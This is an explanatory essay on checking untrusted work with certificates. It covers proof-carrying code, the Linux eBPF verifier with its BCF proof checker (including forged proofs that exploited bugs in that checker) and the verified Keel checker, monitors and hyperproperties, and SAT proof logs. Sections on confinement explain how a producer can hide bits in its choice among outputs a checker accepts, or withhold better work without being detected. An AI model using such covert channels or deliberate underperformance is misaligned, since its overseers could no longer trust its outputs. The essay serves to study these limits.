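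The group also considered attacks through the C compiler. Pollack had thought it unlikely that a fault in the computer or compiler would make a checker accept a false proof. Appel and colleagues replied that an attacker could study the checker and its compiler, look for such a fault and design a proof to exploit it. Their checker uses no library code and compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read and compare with the C source. They thought any formal proof of the checker's correctness would rest on a larger trusted base than the checker's own, but could still give people another reason to trust the checker.

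The drawback was the size of the proofs. A sample proof of general facts about Sparc programs filled 287,285 lines, and the checker took about ten seconds to check it. The plan was to send such general facts once and reuse them to check many programs. But a full system would need about a thousand fairly complicated type rules, each with its own proof.

### Why the method did not spread

Proof-carrying code did not become a normal way to distribute software. The obstacles its developers describe concern the resources that proofs require, not failures of the safety guarantee.

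A programmer who wrote in assembly language had to supply the loop invariants. A certifying compiler removed that work, but it could automatically prove only the kind of safety that the source language already guaranteed. For Java, a host could get that safety without proofs by running ordinary bytecode. The advantages of using proofs were therefore speed and a smaller trusted base, but they required a new compiler that had to keep up with the whole language. Anyone willing to trust the author could use digital signatures instead. Necula and Lee expected a good signature scheme to be faster to check than proofs and much faster to produce.

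The foundational version took even more work. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a later account of the project, says the work started in 1999 and all the pieces were in place by 2005. The project led to a new line of research on proving type systems sound.

Around 2021, a later project, ExoBPF, tried to use proof-carrying code for programs that run inside the Linux kernel. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that ExoBPF's proofs turned out to be very large and that the project disbanded. This is the most direct evidence that such difficulties kept proof-carrying code from gaining users. For the earlier systems, the link is a plausible inference.

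### The Linux verifier and an 800-byte buffer

The BSD Packet Filter, the slow interpreter in the 1996 comparison, has a much more capable descendant in Linux called eBPF. People use eBPF to add code for networking, security and performance measurement to a running kernel. A part of the kernel called the *verifier* first checks that each program always finishes and touches only permitted memory. Linux then compiles the program to machine code so that it runs fast.

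The verifier receives no proof, so it has to work out quickly for itself whether the program is safe. It follows the paths through the program and records a range of possible values for each register, along with any bits whose values are certain. Because it does not record how the values in two registers are related, it may reject a safe program, and the programmer then has to rearrange the code by trial and error until the verifier accepts it.

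Cai and colleagues give an example program that collects two lists of function calls in an 800-byte buffer. The program first calls a Linux helper function, which writes at most 800 bytes at the start of the buffer and returns the number written, s. If s is negative, an error has occurred and the program stops. Otherwise, it calls the helper again to write the second list, starting at byte s and using at most the remaining 800 − s bytes. The second call can't write past byte s + (800 − s) = 800, so the program is safe.

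The verifier, however, rejects the program. It calculates that the starting point s and the length 800 − s each lie between 0 and 800. It then adds the two ranges as if they were unrelated and gets a range from 0 to 1,600, which goes past the end of the buffer. The sum could reach 1,600 only if s were 800 and 0 at the same time, but the ranges don't record that the length depends on s.

More detailed ranges that track relations between registers would solve this but make the verifier slower and more complicated. A general solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that there are none, could handle this case and many others. But solvers can run to more than 500,000 lines of code, far too much to trust inside an operating system kernel.

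The eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, leaves the solver outside and lets in only its proofs. Hao Sun, who developed it with Zhendong Su, offered it to the Linux developers in November 2025. Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, describes what happens when the verifier is about to reject a program:

1. The verifier goes back along the path to find the instructions that affect the doubtful value.
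2. It goes forward through them again, this time recording each calculation exactly as a formula instead of estimating a range.
3. It combines these formulas into a statement that the program takes this path and breaks the safety rule.
4. It pauses and sends the statement to an ordinary program outside the Linux kernel, where a solver called cvc5 looks for a proof that the statement can never be true.
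5. A checker of about 5,000 lines inside the Linux kernel examines the proof. If it is valid, the verifier corrects its range and carries on.

Proof-Carrying BPF, a related project by Cai and Nagarakatte, does the solver's work in advance. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier, finds where it would fail to prove the program safe, and stores all the necessary proofs in the program file.

In the buffer example, the statement to refute is "s is between 0 and 800, and the second write ends after byte 800". The solver's proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes:

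| Steps | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 < 800 is false |
| 1–2 | s + (800 − s) = 800 |
| 3–22 | The second write starts at byte s |
| 23–24 | The second write ends at byte 800 |
| 25–29 | "The second write ends after byte 800" is therefore false |
| 30–31 | According to the statement to refute, the second write ends after byte 800 |
| 32 | Contradiction |

Steps 1 and 2 restore the relation between start and length that the verifier had lost. Steps 3 to 22 prove that s is unchanged when the processor widens it from 32 to 64 bits to compute an address and the safety check cuts the result back to 32 bits, a detail that a person would skip. The proof never uses the fact that s lies between 0 and 800, because the two occurrences of s cancel whatever its value is.

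Other proofs are longer. In one of Sun's examples, a calculation can only give 0 or −134, and a later line runs only if the result is −136. The verifier can't rule out −136, so it examines that line and finds a fault there. The proof that the line is unreachable has 715 steps and takes up about 17 kilobytes.

Sun reports that BCF allowed Linux to accept 403 of 512 safe programs that the verifier had rejected. The largest proof, at 8.4 megabytes, took under three seconds to check. Starovoitov (2025), an eBPF maintainer, replied that many of the failures in the project's collection looked alike, and asked which gaps in the verifier they covered beyond the three in the research paper. The question is fair because, if a few patterns account for most of the 403 programs, the Linux developers could extend the verifier to handle those patterns and do without a proof checker. Sun had sent the patches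 as a request for comments, and Cai and colleagues still had to add them to Linux 6.19 themselves for their 2026 tests.

### Thirteen bugs in the checker

BCF's safety depends on its checker, because anyone can write a false proof and claim that a solver found it. Sun considered the checker much simpler than the verifier. The checker goes through a proof once from beginning to end, and each of its 50 rules can be understood on its own. Sun had tested it on proofs from cvc5, and tools that look for memory errors had found none.

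Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the same checker when they set out to describe it mathematically in the proof assistant Lean. One bug made the checker accept the conclusions of certain steps without examining them. Six were rules that could derive false conclusions from true premises, four were missing checks on a rule's inputs, and two were memory errors in the C code. The researchers forged proofs that exploited some of these bugs, and a Linux kernel with BCF's checker accepted them. Such a forgery can let an unsafe program pass a safety check. As proposed, BCF was available only to privileged users, so an attacker would already have needed some control over the machine.

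Valid proofs had not exposed these bugs. About 7 per cent of the steps in the proofs from BCF's own evaluation, including one in the buffer proof above, were of a kind that the checker accepted without examining. The solver's conclusions at those steps were correct, so nothing went wrong. Only an invalid proof can reveal this kind of bug, and tests that use a working solver's output contain no invalid proofs. Thirteen bugs in 5,000 lines is also well below the fifty or so predicted by Hales's estimate for ordinary software of one bug per hundred lines.

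### Keel, a checker with proofs of its own

In November 2026 the same group published Keel, a replacement that accepts the same certificates. It comes with Lean proofs of three properties.

The first is soundness, which means that if Keel accepts a proof, no values of the program's variables make the refuted statement true. The checker starts with no conclusions, and Cai and colleagues proved that each of the 50 rules adds only conclusions that follow from the statement under examination. An accepted proof ends in a contradiction, so the statement implies a contradiction and can never be true. Because the rules are independent, which Sun had offered as a reason to trust BCF's checker, Cai and colleagues could prove them sound one at a time.

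One of the 50 rules looks up algebraic identities in a table, and errors in BCF's table had caused some of the bugs. Each of the 164 entries in Keel's table has its own proof, so a developer adding another has to prove only the new identity. Cai and colleagues added 13 entries this way, typically with 35 lines of Lean each, and did not have to change any C functions.

The second property concerns the C code in the Linux kernel, which could behave differently from the Lean version even if the Lean version is sound. The C code accepts a proof only if the Lean version does, never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and releases all the memory it has used. This holds even if Linux refuses a request for memory partway through. Proving this property was by far the largest task, and the proof is 52,398 lines long.

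The third property is a limit on resources. Even a sound checker could be dangerous if a small, cleverly built certificate took hours to check. Keel therefore limits its time and memory use with two budgets, each proportional to the size of the input. It deducts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. This could in principle make Keel reject a safe program, but it cannot make it accept an unsafe one. None of the certificates in the tests ran out of budget.

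Keel gave the same result as BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files in BCF's collection, loading 1,226 and rejecting 362. Keel also accepted 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker had rejected, and it rejected the forged certificates. Inside the Linux kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4 per cent of certificates. Most certificates took 12 or 13 microseconds with either checker. Keel used slightly more memory.

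At about 6,600 lines of C, Keel is larger than the checker it replaces. This departs from the idea of a checker small enough to read, since the reason to trust Keel is its proof. What a sceptic has to read instead is the statement of the theorems and the parts that they take for granted:

- the Linux verifier, which constructs the statement to refute
- the definitions of computer arithmetic and of the C-like language in which the group wrote Keel
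- the assumptions about how Linux responds to Keel's requests
- a 268-line program that prints Keel as ordinary C
- the C compiler

Lean has to be sound too. Appel and colleagues had expected a proof about a checker to rest on a larger trusted base, and here it does. But many other people use and examine Lean, whereas few would ever have read 6,600 lines written for one purpose. AI models helped write both the proofs, which Lean checks, and the printing program, which has no comparable check.

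The verifier is the most important item on the list. It does the same job as Necula and Lee's procedure for computing the verification condition, which Appel and Felty had removed from the trusted base. If the verifier leaves something out of the statement to be proved, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. The verifier still approves most programs by its own analysis, without a proof.

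*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, would return to something closer to the 1996 design. A tool outside the Linux kernel would find all the loop invariants and other facts that show an eBPF program is safe. A checker inside the kernel would confirm, for example, that an invariant holds when a loop starts, that each iteration preserves it, and that it justifies every memory access. Fink's group at the Technical University of Munich has a prototype that handles a subset of eBPF. To keep certificates manageable, the prototype uses a few rules designed for eBPF instead of the general proofs of earlier projects. Early results suggest that it does particularly well on larger programs, where the current verifier must explore many paths.

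The proposal names the safety policy as a central problem. In 1996 Necula and Lee could state the policy for packet filters in a few lines, but a policy for eBPF has to cover every instruction, every Linux function a program may call and every kind of object it may handle. It also has to change whenever Linux does. Fink asks the eBPF developers whether anyone could maintain such a policy.

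## What a safety policy cannot say

In May 2025 someone published two packages, faster_log and async_println, in the public code library for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Pearce (2025), in *crates.io*, reports that both copied a legitimate logging package and that the logging still worked. But when a program packed up its log files, extra code searched them for cryptocurrency private keys and sent any it found to an outside web address. The packages had 8,424 downloads before the library's staff deleted them in September.

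None of this requires a forbidden memory access. The code read files it was supposed to read and sent a message over a network, as many legitimate programs do. If a host's policy covered only memory, these packages could have come with a valid proof, and the host's checker would have been correct to accept them.

Some harms that a policy omits can be added to it, but others cannot be described by any rule about what a program does in a single run.

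### Safety and liveness

A *run* of a program is the sequence of states it passes through. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of acceptable runs. A program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

A *safety property* rules out a bad event. Any run that violates it does so by a definite point, and nothing the program does later can repair the violation. "The program never writes outside its buffer" is a safety property, because one forbidden write is enough to violate it.

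A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happen. No matter how a run begins, it can still continue in a way that satisfies the property. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property because an answer can still arrive after any wait.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it eventually stops". Safety proofs use invariants, like the loop invariants in proof-carrying code, while liveness proofs typically use a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever.

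Necula and Lee's theorem that an accepted program never gets stuck covers only safety, so a program that loops forever satisfies it. The ban on backward jumps, which ensured that their packet filters finished, is also a safety property.

### What a monitor can enforce

Instead of demanding a proof, a host can watch a program as it runs and halt it just before it breaks a rule. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce:

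1. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so the policy must judge each run on its own.
2. The monitor can't see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. It therefore can't let an unacceptable beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
3. The monitor must act after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show by some definite point.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions. One example is "send no messages after reading a file". The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and it halts the program at the first attempt to send a message afterwards. This rule would have stopped the theft of the keys, but it would also stop a legitimate program that uploads its logs.

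A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. One example is "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because a monitor can halt a program but not the clock. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to separate actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

A proof about the program's text can establish more than a monitor can, because the text determines every run the program could make. Such a proof can show that a program always finishes, which no monitor can guarantee, and it can compare one run with another. Schneider therefore put compilers and theorem provers in a different class from monitors, and left open how much more they could enforce.

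### A policy about two runs

Many people would want a policy that a secret must not affect a program's output. Suppose that the secret is a single bit and that each of three programs prints one digit:

| Program | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Program A always prints 0, program B always prints 1, and program C prints a secret that is either 0 or 1. Only C leaks the secret. But C's run with secret 0 is identical to A's, and its run with secret 1 is identical to B's. A rule that judges each run separately and accepts A and B must therefore accept both of C's runs, and so must accept C. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs.

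In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the name *hyperproperty* for a policy that applies to all of a program's runs taken together. A property is a set of acceptable runs. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, which amounts to a list of acceptable programs. A limit on the average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a property of single runs.

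### The refinement paradox

Specifications usually leave some choices open so that programmers can pick whatever is fastest or simplest. A program *refines* a specification if it does only what the specification permits. Refinement is harmless for ordinary properties, because if every permitted run is acceptable, so is every run of the program.

Secrecy can be lost in this step. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the specification satisfies the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A program that always prints the secret does only what the specification permits, but it violates the policy. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, calls this the *refinement paradox*. Even the instruction "choose any value" permits a program to choose the secret value.

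A programmer who works for the specification's author has little reason to fill a gap this way on purpose, but an untrusted producer may be an attacker.

### Ten bits in a free choice

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a more general form of the problem. Even when a customer who runs someone else's service program has blocked all unauthorised access to data, the program can still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Preventing such leaks is the *confinement problem*.

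Some leaks use ordinary storage, such as a file that the owner can read later. Others use effects that nobody intended for communication, such as how much the service slows down the rest of the computer. A leak can also use a message that the owner is entitled to receive, such as a copy of the bill. Lampson estimates that even a bill in a restricted format could carry a few bits or tens of bits of the customer's data.

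The bill can carry data because more than one amount would look acceptable, and the same applies to any output that a checker examines. The claim that 8,051 is composite has two certificates of the kind described earlier, 83 × 97 and 97 × 83, and the checker accepts either. The producer can use the order of the factors to answer one yes-or-no question for anyone who sees the certificate and knows the code. With four acceptable outputs it could answer two such questions, and with 1,024 (2¹⁰) it could answer ten. A choice among N acceptable outputs can carry up to log₂ N bits, and the specification does not constrain what those bits convey.

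Programs leave a lot of room for hidden messages. Ten places where two instructions could go in either order give 1,024 versions, enough to carry 10 bits. The proof in Necula and Lee's first example holds whatever number the program adds, so if that number could be anything from 0 to 255, it could carry 8 bits. A hundred outputs with 1,024 options each can carry 1,000 bits. Certificates can carry additional bits, since a true statement usually has many proofs. A host that discards each proof after checking it, as in the Java system, keeps the message in the proof from going any further.

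The producer can use this freedom without an accomplice by picking whichever of the 1,024 outputs has the other effects it likes best. The ten bits then measure how much selection the producer can exercise, and even a small amount could matter if one of the outputs is harmful in a way the specification leaves out.

### Work that is missing or mediocre

A checker can reject work, but it cannot make anyone produce it. Schneider describes an online trade policy that allows a seller who has taken a customer's payment to do nothing except deliver the service. A seller who takes the money and then stops obeys this policy. A guarantee of delivery would be a liveness property. A proof could show that a program always delivers once it is running, but somebody still has to write the program and the proof.

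The user also learns very little from a missing proof. Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one, so the user can't tell whether the producer failed, refused or never tried. The user can at least see that no proof has arrived, and can ask another producer.

Mediocre work is harder to notice. If the specification calls for a route of less than 500 kilometres between two cities, the checker accepts both a 499-kilometre route and a 310-kilometre one. The longer route doesn't show whether the producer knew of the shorter one. The specification could require the shortest route, but then the producer would also have to prove that no shorter route exists.

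Lampson notes that customers of a faulty service can show its wrong outputs when they ask for a refund, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. A correct answer that is worse than the producer could have given is more like a leak, because the customer has no wrong output to show.

### What stricter checks cost

One reply is to write stronger policies. Appel and Felten (2001) showed how to specify a wide variety of them for proof-carrying code. But someone has to write each policy correctly. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Stronger rules also forbid some harmless behaviour. Since no monitor can enforce secrecy exactly, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, and they halt some programs that would have leaked nothing.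 Similarly, the safety property "answer within 1,000 steps" can stand in for "answer eventually", but it excludes a program that would have answered at step 1,001.

Another reply is to accept only one output for each input, so that N is 1 and log₂ N is 0. For 8,051, it is enough to require the smaller factor first. Lampson's *masking* works on this principle. The customer determines everything the service sends through a channel, for example by calculating the bill from published prices. The service's only remaining choice is whether to refuse the job.

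For anything complicated, the author of the specification then has to settle details that would otherwise be left to the programmer. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues recorded how much work this took for seL4, a small operating system kernel. An earlier proof had shown that its C code refines its specification. The group wanted to prove that seL4 also prevents programs in separate partitions from learning one another's data, except where the configuration allows it. Because of the refinement paradox, the specification couldn't leave open any choice whose result a program could see. They found several places where the C code settled such a choice using internal data that the specification didn't mention. Removing these choices from the specification took about 23 person-months, almost as long as the 26 spent on the security proofs.

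Morgan's alternative keeps the open choices but changes what counts as refinement, so that a program may never reveal more about hidden data than its specification does. Programmers can then no longer use some familiar refinement steps that involve hidden data. They also have to assume that an attacker sees which branches the program takes and every value a visible variable holds, including values the program later overwrites. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests a less demanding option, limiting how many bits a channel can carry.

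A policy about pairs of runs can also become an ordinary safety property of a larger program. *Self-composition* joins two copies of the program and renames the variables in the second. The producer then proves that if the two copies have equal public inputs, they have equal public outputs, whatever the secrets are. The proof is easy for program A in the table because both copies print 0. No proof exists for program C because the copies print different digits when one secret is 0 and the other is 1.

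Clarkson and Schneider extended this to any policy whose violations always show in some fixed number of partial runs, k. The proof then has to deal with k copies of the program at once. For some policies, no fixed k is enough. Suppose a system can split a secret into any number of shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The policy is that the system never outputs a full set of shares, even over many runs. If each run outputs one share, exposing a violation takes as many runs as there are shares, and that number has no limit. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the languages and checking methods that researchers have since developed for such policies.

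Even a proof about pairs of runs covers only the channels in its model. The seL4 proof doesn't cover precise timing, so how long an operation takes may still leak information from one program to another. Murray and colleagues argue that on modern commodity hardware, engineers can reduce such leaks but not rule them out.

These proofs also don't restrict which of the passing programs the producer sends. If programs A and B both keep the host's secret, both pass, but the producer can still reveal one bit of something it knows by sending A instead of B. Ruling this out in the same way would require treating the producer as the program and proving that its secrets have no effect on what it sends. That would take a detailed understanding of how the producer works, which certificates were meant to make unnecessary.

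## Certificates for algorithms, compilers and solvers, 1989 to the present

Proof-carrying code requires a proof about everything a program could do. Often, though, a user only needs to know that one answer is right. The program that found the answer can then have bugs, as long as a checker catches the ones that affect this answer.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) applied this idea to programs that supply no certificates. The checker runs the program on the user's input and on other inputs it chooses, and looks for answers that cannot all be right. It must almost always approve the answer if the program is correct on every input, and almost always report a bug if the program's answer to the user's input is wrong.

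One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. If the program answers "different", the checker picks one of the networks at random, scrambles its node names, and asks the program which network it was. This follows the earlier exchange about systems of equations, with the program in the producer's place. If the program answers "the same", the checker uses further questions to work out which names match, then confirms the matching directly.

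### Two teams or an odd cycle

Many algorithms can produce a certificate with little extra work. The computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn traces the idea back to al-Khwarizmi's method of checking multiplication, and says that the software library LEDA was the first large project to adopt it as a design principle, in 1995. Errors in LEDA's code had prompted the decision. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) gives the example of LEDA's test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, which had a bug that nobody noticed during two years of intensive use.

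Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two teams so that no two pupils who have quarrelled are on the same team. The quarrels are Ada–Ben, Ben–Cem, Cem–Dora, Dora–Eli and Eli–Ada. A certifying program can work like this:

1. Put Ada on the red team, everyone who has quarrelled with Ada on the blue team, everyone still unplaced who has quarrelled with them on the red team, and so on. For each pupil, record whose quarrel led there. If some pupils remain, start again with one of them.
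2. If no quarrel joins two teammates, return the teams as the certificate.
3. Otherwise, trace the records back from both teammates until they meet, and return the resulting cycle of quarrels.

Here Ben and Eli go on the blue team and Cem and Dora on the red team, but Cem and Dora have quarrelled. The program follows its records back from Cem through Ben to Ada, and from Dora through Eli to Ada, and returns the cycle Ada–Ben–Cem–Dora–Eli–Ada, which contains five quarrels. Teams must alternate along the cycle, and because five is odd, Ada would have to be on both teams.

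A program checks a pair of teams by confirming that every pupil is on exactly one team and that every quarrel is between pupils on different teams. It checks a cycle by confirming that each quarrel in the cycle is in the original list, that the cycle closes and that its length is odd.

Systems of linear equations also have short certificates, whether or not they are solvable. If a system is solvable, any solution is a certificate. If it isn't, Mehlhorn uses a list of multipliers, one for each equation, so that adding the multiplied equations gives a contradiction. For x + y = 1 and 2x + 2y = 3, the multipliers −2 and 1 give 0 = 1.

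### Checking each compilation

A proof that a compiler always translates correctly has to be redone whenever the compiler changes, which discourages people from improving the compiler. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation instead. After the compiler runs, a program called an analyzer compares the source with the output and produces either a proof that they correspond or a counterexample, a run on which they behave differently. A very simple checker then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the compiler or the analyzer.

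Their example is a program in the language Signal that reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads another. Given 3 and then 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The compiler translates the program into a C loop that performs one step per pass. Partway through a pass, the C variables may match nothing in the source program, but they always should at one point near the end. The proof shows that the two programs match when the C code first reaches this point, and that if they match there once, they match there the next time. By induction, they match there in runs of any length.

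The specification is the source program, which somebody has already written. A faithful translation of a faulty program therefore passes.

In proof-carrying code, the host computes the verification condition mechanically, but Necula and Lee had to write the loop invariant by hand. Pnueli and colleagues thought their own method had an advantage because it was fully automatic, but they were not quite right that people had to generate the verification condition by hand. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) later applied Pnueli and colleagues' method to the widely used GNU C compiler, comparing the program before and after each stage of compilation.

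Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, also relies on translation: it turns each program into logical questions for a solver. If a question is mistranslated, the solver's answer is useless. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) validated the last step of this translation for all 3,726 questions from 20 Rust packages, but the earlier steps must still be trusted.

### Proof logs from SAT solvers

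A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. The formula is a list of *clauses*, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold, such as "x or not y". If the solver answers "satisfiable", it supplies the values, and a checker confirms that they make every clause true. If it answers "unsatisfiable", which may mean that no attack or fault exists, there are no values to check.

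A *refutation* is a certificate for "unsatisfiable". The simplest kind uses one rule, called *resolution*. From "x or A" and "not x or B" it derives "A or B", since x is either false, which leaves A, or true, which leaves B. Philipp's example of an unsatisfiable formula has four clauses, and resolution refutes it in three steps:

| Line | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | Given |
| 2 | x or not y | Given |
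| 3 | not x or y | Given |
| 4 | not x or not y | Given |
| 5 | x | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 6 | not x | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 7 | The empty clause, which nothing can make true | Lines 5 and 6 |

With two variables, trying all four combinations would be just as quick. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and the shortest refutation may also become very long.

Solvers derive new clauses as they search, and a *proof log* records these in order. The checker tests each new clause by assuming it is false and following the consequences. For line 5, it assumes x is false. Line 1 then forces y to be true, which makes line 2 false, so x must be true. The LRAT log format lists the lines to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. The solver-made proofs inside Linux come from a related kind of solver that also handles arithmetic.

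### Two hundred terabytes

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) settled whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a *Pythagorean triple*, three numbers with a² + b² = c². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot. In the formula that encodes the problem, each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, contributes two clauses, one requiring a member of the triple in the first group and the other requiring a member in the second.

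The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²), but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, while the refutation for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. Its final contradiction is easy to follow. The groups are interchangeable, so the solver could put 2,520 in the first group without loss of generality. Every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 then has 5,180 and 5,865 in the first group and 625 and 7,800 in the second. Both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² equal 7,825², so 7,825 fits in neither group. Most of the refutation establishes where those four numbers must go, which took a million separate cases.

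Solving the problem took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking the log took about 16,000. Even compressed, the log filled 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte description of how they had split the cases. A sceptic could use this description to regenerate the log in about 13,000 hours and then check it. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the link to the file no longer worked by August 2026.

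*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run, which used a checker that had been proved correct. Solving took 508 processor-days, adding hints to the logs took 871, and checking the logs took 2,608. The checker needed only 67 megabytes of memory, but it used about five times as much processor time as the solver.

Verified checkers have since become much faster. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, a proof format that lets a fast, untrusted program add the hints, since wrong hints can only make the verified checker reject the log. Newer solvers write the hints themselves. AI agents wrote Philipp's verified checker, which is as fast as the fastest unverified checker on one processor thread and takes 38 per cent as long on eight.

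Storage is no longer an obstacle either, because a log can be checked as the solver produces it. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. The solver sent its log straight to a verified checker. Szeider solved the problem again and turned 174 terabytes of logs into a theorem in Lean without storing them. Lean's kernel doesn't repeat the check, so the theorem also depends on Lean's compiler being correct. Without stored logs, anyone who doubts the result has to solve the problem again.

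Philipp also found that three unverified checkers accept refutations of satisfiable formulas. One of them, drat-trim, treats numbers that begin with 0 as octal, so it reads "not x₀₁₀" as "not x₈" instead of "not x₁₀". It therefore reports a contradiction between the clauses "x₈" and "not x₀₁₀", which don't conflict. The error is harmless if nobody writes numbers with leading zeros, but a checker isn't supposed to rely on the producer to avoid them.

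A verified checker can still receive the wrong formula. The solver Sundance ignores commands that withdraw an assumption, so it may refute a set of assumptions that the user no longer holds. Philipp's verified checker accepted one of Sundance's refutations, which was valid for the formula supplied. The remedy, which Necula and Lee used, is to have the checker's side derive the statement to be proved from the original input.

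### Reading only a few bits

A checker that makes random choices and tolerates a small chance of error can read much less of the proof. The producer first has to rewrite the proof so that any error spreads through most of the text. In an ordinary proof, a single wrong line among a million can invalidate the whole proof, and spot checks would probably miss that line.

Polynomials can encode a proof so that changing any part of it changes almost all of the encoding. Suppose the proof is a list of 1,000 numbers. The producer uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial and writes out a table of its values at 1,000,003 points, keeping only remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003. Two different polynomials with 1,000 coefficients agree at no more than 999 points, so changing one number in the list changes over 99.9 per cent of the table. The checker also needs random tests to confirm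 that the table comes from a polynomial and that the underlying list is a valid proof, and the hard part is designing tests that need only a few lookups.

According to the *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), every true claim in NP has a proof that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. Each independent repetition of the test halves the maximum chance of error. The producer still has to find an ordinary proof and rewrite it in the longer form that the checker reads.

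Questioning producers can reduce the checker's work even further. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a checker that questions two producers who cannot communicate with each other. To verify a computation of T steps, the checker needs slightly more time than it takes to read the input, plus time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of T. Blockchain companies, including Ethereum, use descendants of these methods. Many practical versions are sound only against cheating producers with limited computing power.

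### Models that prove their own answers

A machine-learning model's average accuracy doesn't tell a user whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to prove each answer to a hand-written checker. The checker's soundness holds for every input and every possible model. The model's success rate, which they call *verifiability*, is the share of inputs for which it gives the correct answer and proves it.

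They tested this on greatest common divisors. For 21 and 15 the answer is 3, and the certificate is the pair −2 and 3, because −2 × 21 + 3 × 15 = 3. The checker confirms this sum and that 3 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 21 and 15 also divides the sum, which is 3, so no common divisor can be larger than 3.

Amit and colleagues trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

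| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for certificates that pass | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with certificates and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The checker in this experiment never accepts a wrong answer, so the gap between the columns is made up of correct answers that a user would have to discard. Showing the model intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this problem, nearly closed the gap. The experiment shows that a model can learn to supply certificates, but a checker could compute the answer to this task itself, without a certificate, because Euclid's algorithm finds the divisor in a few steps. Each task also required its own model.

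Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is now a common way to train language models, and Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their reward method. However, such training often compares the model's answer with a known one, which gives no certificate to a user with a new question. Other researchers also train the checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts these learned checkers with hand-written ones, which people can prove sound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies checking by a person who may make mistakes.

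### Where no compact certificate exists

Team-splitting and common divisors suit the method because every correct answer has a short certificate. For the Pythagorean triples problem, nobody knows whether a short refutation exists. Heule and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit exists for any number of groups. They think it conceivable that each case can be proved only by a proof like theirs, and that these proofs grow so fast that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove the general statement.

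Interaction doesn't always help either. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider an AI model that drafts a long contract, where only humans can judge whether each passage is right. They cite a proof that no interactive method works for every computation that consults an outside source of this kind. If the result depends on every judgment, the checker has to obtain them all, so checking saves no human effort.

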